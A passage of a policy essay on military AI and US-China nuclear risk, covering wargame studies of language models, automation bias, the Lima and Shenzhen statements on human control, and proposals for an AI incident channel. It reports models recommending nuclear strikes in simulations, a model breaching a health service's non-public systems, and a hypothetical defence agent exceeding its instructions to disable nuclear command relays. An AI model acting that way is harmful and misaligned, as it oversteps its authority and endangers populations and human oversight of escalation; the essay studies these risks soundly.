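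Models also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For DeepSeek, the Chinese model that PLA procurement documents repeatedly name, the figure was 25 per cent. On 42 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once. An officer who asked it only once could therefore get a recommendation that would change if he or she asked again. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation, so a military could make the answers more consistent. That would not make the advice better, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

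A model's choices can also depend on the language of the question. When its side was already winning in Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. Jensen and colleagues used only English, and Touchent used English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, so neither study shows what a model would recommend to a Chinese officer who asked in Chinese.

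League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong result. A model in a text game is also quite different from a fielded command system, which would have its own data and instructions and which officers could ignore. The models that Payne, Touchent and Jensen tested were at least a generation behind the best models of December 2026.

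### Whether people follow the machine's advice

A model's bad advice is dangerous only if somebody acts on it. Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean the tendency to trust a machine too much, and "algorithm aversion" to mean the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI too little or too much in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

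This pattern differs from the one Horowitz expects for a new military technology, in which people trust it too much at first and are later disappointed. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how an army's trust would change over the years. But it suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make some officers more likely to accept a false warning.

Soldiers may judge AI better than the public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) made a similar comparison of a group from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public. The military group judged AI's abilities more accurately and was less prone to automation bias. This gives some support to the view that armed forces will use AI carefully, although the Patriot crews who trusted their air-defence system too much in 2003 were also trained soldiers.

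The West Point study also warns that some failures begin with senior officers. If they buy a poor system and give its operators ten seconds to check each target, even a sceptical operator can do little to prevent a failure.

Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. A government that feared a first strike could see this as another reason to automate retaliation.

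Few of these experiments include Chinese officers. Americans played China in the National Security Institute's game, and the Chinese participants in Horowitz and Kahn's survey were ordinary adults. PLA officers might be harder to mislead than West Point cadets, since many Chinese military writers distrust AI. Or they might follow AI's advice more closely if their superiors had ordered them to use it and would punish them for mistakes made without it.

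## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". By the end of 2026 the two governments had added a dialogue on AI, a plan for a channel to report incidents, and an understanding about conventional war that each side describes differently. Competing hard over AI has evidently not stopped them from discussing its dangers, but nothing they have agreed limits what either country may build.

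### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI when Xi and Donald Trump met in Busan in 2025. It also reports that the two leaders agreed to start a new government dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026.

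Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in Beijing that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. He added that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). His reasoning fits the race models in which a leader who is comfortably ahead can be more careful. It also suggests that Washington might lose interest in talks if China caught up.

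On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials proposed a dialogue in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he named AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers.

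China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The officials in charge, Bessent and He, were therefore mainly responsible for tariffs and do not command any weapons.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own version of the result. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue is due "by November 2026" in the White House version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version, which also uses "AI" instead of "SI". The two are otherwise nearly identical, which is good evidence that officials had agreed on a text.

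China's account of the leaders' meeting went further and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the Lima statement, which names a single decision that a person must make. The new sentence covers all AI, but it is vaguer because "control" could mean almost anything.

Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

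It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, after the leaders had met again, Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next dialogue was set for that month, but did not report that it had happened. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. They may count the leaders' meeting as that round, because Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

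### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should guard against its safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xinhua). It does not mention military operations or report any reply from Trump.

Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails". He said the two leaders had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

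Bessent made a much stronger claim in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that people should take part in military decisions, but he worded this in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each wording would allow different weapons.

| Wording | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | A drone that finds and sinks a warship by itself | A campaign that software plans and a general approves |
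|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Forbidden, unless launching it counts | Allowed |
| Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed if a person sends it out | Allowed |
| Xi: AI "always remains under human control" | Allowed if the crew can switch it off | Allowed if the crew can recall it | Allowed |

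The row for Xi is based on the assumption that "control" means what it meant in China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, that people can suspend a weapon at any time. All three wordings allow the last case, even if the general reads the plan for only a minute before approving it, so none of them deals with bad advice from software.

Neither government appears to have published a text with Bessent's wording, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi as an agreement, or Xi may have accepted the point in private and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish a promise that binds the PLA. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, the September texts are much better evidence of what China has accepted.

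The leaders expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting that year. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had stripped down the G20's agenda. The business left over from Shenzhen is mostly trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

### Why this is not arms control

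Arms control limits weapons and usually lets each side check on the other. New START, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections to check the count. Lonergan points out that the AI arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI or change the balance between them. The United States could double its stock of AI chips, and China its drone swarms, without violating them.

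Lonergan therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival, and compares them with the Cold War measures that Washington and Moscow built up over decades.

| Measure | What the countries agreed |
|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between the two capitals |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of an unexplained nuclear incident, or of interference with missile-warning systems, if it could lead to nuclear war |
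| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Notice at least 21 days before a manoeuvre by more than 25,000 troops |
| Stockholm agreement, 1986 | Notice 42 days before smaller manoeuvres, and a limited right to inspect them |
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Notice at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile |

The later measures specify the event that requires a message. A general knows whether 25,000 troops are on exercise, and other countries can often see them. The US and China have not published such a threshold for their channel. They also have not said who will staff it or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread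 a technical fault as an attack.

A threshold for which incidents warrant a call would be hard to define. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, the White House might have treated the breach as a serious incident, a company's mistake or too minor for a call. Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers, not the agents, for a similar attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The American term "SI incidents" is also unclear, since a collision between two naval drones would count only if "SI" means any AI.

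A missile launch is also hard to hide, so a government loses little by announcing it. The other side may not notice an AI incident, and reporting one could reveal a secret program or a weakness its rival could exploit, so each government will be tempted to report only what the other has probably noticed already. Even so, the incidents a rival has noticed are the ones that most need explaining in a crisis.

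### A fault in a nuclear command network

The best-developed ideas for such a channel come from unofficial talks. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network in which American and Chinese experts meet at think tanks and universities. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of talks since 2019 and published lists of AI terms so that each side knows what the other means by them.

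In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They want governments to prepare for dangers such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

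Suppose American and Chinese ships are facing each other near Taiwan when an American AI agent defending a military network detects an intruder. The agent follows the connection back into China and starts shutting down the computers it finds there, some of which relay orders to missile bases. Officers in Beijing see the relays fail one after another. The agent may have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions, or been hijacked by a third party, but a first strike might also begin this way.

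Suppose the officers put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. They think an innocent American government would send a message calling the incident an accident 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one would send the same message as a trick 40 per cent of the time. A more useful message would include a way for Chinese engineers to shut the agent down themselves. An innocent government might send that 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 5 per cent.

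| What Beijing receives | Chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 per cent |
| A message that it was an accident | 11 per cent |
| No message, though Beijing expected one | 43 per cent |
| A message with a way to stop the agent | 2 per cent |

A message that the other side can check helps much more than a bare assurance, which helps only a little because a liar can send it too. The third row shows a danger in setting up any channel. Once Beijing expects a call, silence looks like guilt, even if the Americans just haven't noticed what their software is doing. Jiang's proposed hotline would partly deal with this, because a government could use it to say that it was still investigating.

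Qi Haotian of Peking University, a contributor to the Tsinghua collection, wants officials to use the channel only to find out whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to settle blame or end the crisis. Qi suggests a short standard form that gives the time of the incident, the sector affected, how sure the sender is about who caused it, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain it. An officer could fill this in within minutes, without waiting for a diplomat to draft a letter.

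Sisson and Jiang also want rules that would prevent the incident. Sisson's rule would let only a person start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Jiang's would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems by itself or to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. The American agent would have broken both rules when it entered the relays. But its designers may not have known that the relays were part of nuclear command, particularly if China uses the same network for conventional forces. To make the rules work, each country might have to tell the other which computers to avoid, which would give an attacker a list of targets.

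Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The various accounts of Shenzhen suggest that such a definition is needed. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls on an existing military hotline after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days.

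This problem is much worse when the faulty software is Chinese, because an officer in Beijing would need permission to admit the fault. When the software is American, a Chinese officer only has to receive the message and pass it on. The two governments could reduce the problem by authorising duty officers in advance to send Qi's form.

### Useful steps or decoration

Supporters of such steps can point to the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. Dong Ting, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that the hotline set up the following year resolved none of the basic disputes but on several occasions gave leaders a few hours to think. In 1967, for example, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli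 forces had attacked.

The two superpowers were building thousands of nuclear warheads in those years. A communication channel can therefore reduce the risk of misunderstanding even if it does nothing to slow an arms race. It can work without trust as long as both sides want to avoid an accidental war.

The talks may have other benefits. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably learn about the United States too. That would make both sides less likely to overestimate each other, but it would also give both a reason to say little. Support for human control has also outlasted Biden's presidency, which few of his China policies have done.

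One argument that the agreements are cosmetic is that the rivalry over AI continued while they were being made. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. Bessent insisted that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A China Daily editorial the week before Shenzhen accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

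China's government has been no less competitive. In the week before the Washington summit, its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had taken on a key role in battle.

The promises also require little of either government. Neither has said it wants a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, so the Lima promise probably ruled out something neither wanted. Lora Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, considered the statement an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were putting more AI into nuclear and related systems. That does not break the promise, which concerns only the final decision. A year after Lima, Breaking Defense (2025) was still urging the leaders to have officials work out how to implement and verify the promise.

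China has also cut off talks before. It suspended several military channels in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. This record suggests that Beijing might close an incident channel during a Taiwan crisis, when the two countries would need it most.

The critics are right that the agreements do nothing to slow the race. The chip restrictions are weaker evidence against the channel, since a government can try to stay ahead of a rival and still want to know that a cyberattack was an accident. China's decision to hold the Shenzhen meeting days after the new chip rule suggests that the talks can continue despite some hostility. The channel's more serious weakness is that, as far as the public record shows, it exists only as a plan. The Soviet hotline was working within three months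 of the agreement to build it. If Washington and Beijing named duty officers, agreed on a threshold and ran a drill, they would have a comparable channel.

### What Chinese scholars want

The Chinese contributors to the Tsinghua collection support the talks, and they blame Washington more than Beijing for how hard they are to hold. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's security centre, criticises the American habit of discussing AI as a race to win. She worries that as AI becomes more autonomous, governments will increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts. The scholars are at universities in Beijing and Shanghai and could hardly blame their own government in the same way. Their technical proposals, however, do not depend on who is at fault.

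They also have fairly modest expectations. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, thinks nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness soon, and would rather strengthen the principle agreed in Lima than rush into detailed military talks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, partly because AI could have benefits there. He suggests that officials instead divide the work of nuclear forces into steps and decide which ones AI must not perform. They might allow software that checks a radar for faults but not software that selects targets.

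Qi goes further on nuclear policy and calls for no-first-use pledges, including mutual ones, to reduce the pressure to strike first. The United States has never made such a pledge and does not rely on China's, so this proposal is probably the least likely to succeed.

Dong is concerned with fake videos. In a crisis, a realistic video of a Chinese officer ordering an attack could spread within hours, while experts might need days to prove it false. Dong suggests that the two governments consult through their crisis channels for a few hours before responding publicly to such a video. They could also agree on compatible labels for AI-generated content, so that each could trace a video made with the other's software. Neither step would require them to reveal anything about their weapons.

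Several of these scholars want other countries to join. Sun would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and a similar proposal appeared in Breaking Defense. Britain and France have already issued their own statements, so Russia would be the most important addition. Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the three had met together in person, but neither Washington nor Beijing has announced that Russia will join the AI dialogue.
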